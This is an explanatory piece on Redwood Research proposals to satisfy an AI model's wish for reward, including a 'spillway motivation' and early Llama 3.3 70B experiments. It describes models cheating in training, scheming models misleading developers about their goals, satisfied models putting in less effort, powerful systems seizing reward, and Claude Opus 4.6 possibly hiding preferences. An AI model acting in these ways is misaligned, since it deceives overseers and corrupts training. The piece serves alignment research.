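Satisfying a model's wish for reward could backfire if the model also has other goals. Mallen considers a system that is 90% reward-seeking and 10% interested in long-term power. Once its wish for reward was satisfied, its interest in power would guide its behavior, so he thinks the policy would probably be bad. If the other 10% is a real wish to help, he thinks the policy could be very good. Developers would therefore need to know what else a model wants before deciding whether to use the policy, and a schemer would have a strong reason to mislead them.

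A satisfied system might also put in less effort, since the pursuit of a higher score may be what keeps a model working after its code has failed for the tenth time. A bonus would restore some of that motivation, but also some of the incentive to cheat. Mallen doesn't expect any of this to restrain a system vastly more powerful than people, because seizing its reward could be more certain than relying on people to give it.

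Finding out what a model wants is difficult too. Mallen offered Claude Opus 4.6 either a $50 donation to charity or a 90% chance of whatever cheap thing it wanted most. In one of two attempts, it reluctantly chose the donation, which he paid. In the other, it refused to choose. It generally denied having preferences of its own. The denial might be true, or the model might have judged that admitting to preferences would look bad.

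The plan also doesn't stop cheating by habit, because a model that cheats habitually will continue even when it already has the maximum score. Anders Woodruff and Mallen therefore suggest giving a model a particular desire for score before reinforcement learning begins. They call this a spillway motivation, after the channel that carries floodwater around a dam. If training then rewards cheating, it should strengthen this desire and not something more dangerous. Once the model is in use, developers would tell it truthfully that its score is already at the maximum. Redwood Research acknowledges that the desire might crowd out better motives, and that emphasizing score could lead to more cheating in training.

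In early experiments on Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, the method reduced cheating after training, but only if researchers had first trained the model on examples of the reasoning they wanted. One reader pointed out that the model might have learned to cheat under one prompt and failed to carry the habit over to another, rather than having been satisfied. Another suggested testing the model with the training prompt, changing only the few words about whether it is in training or already has a full score.
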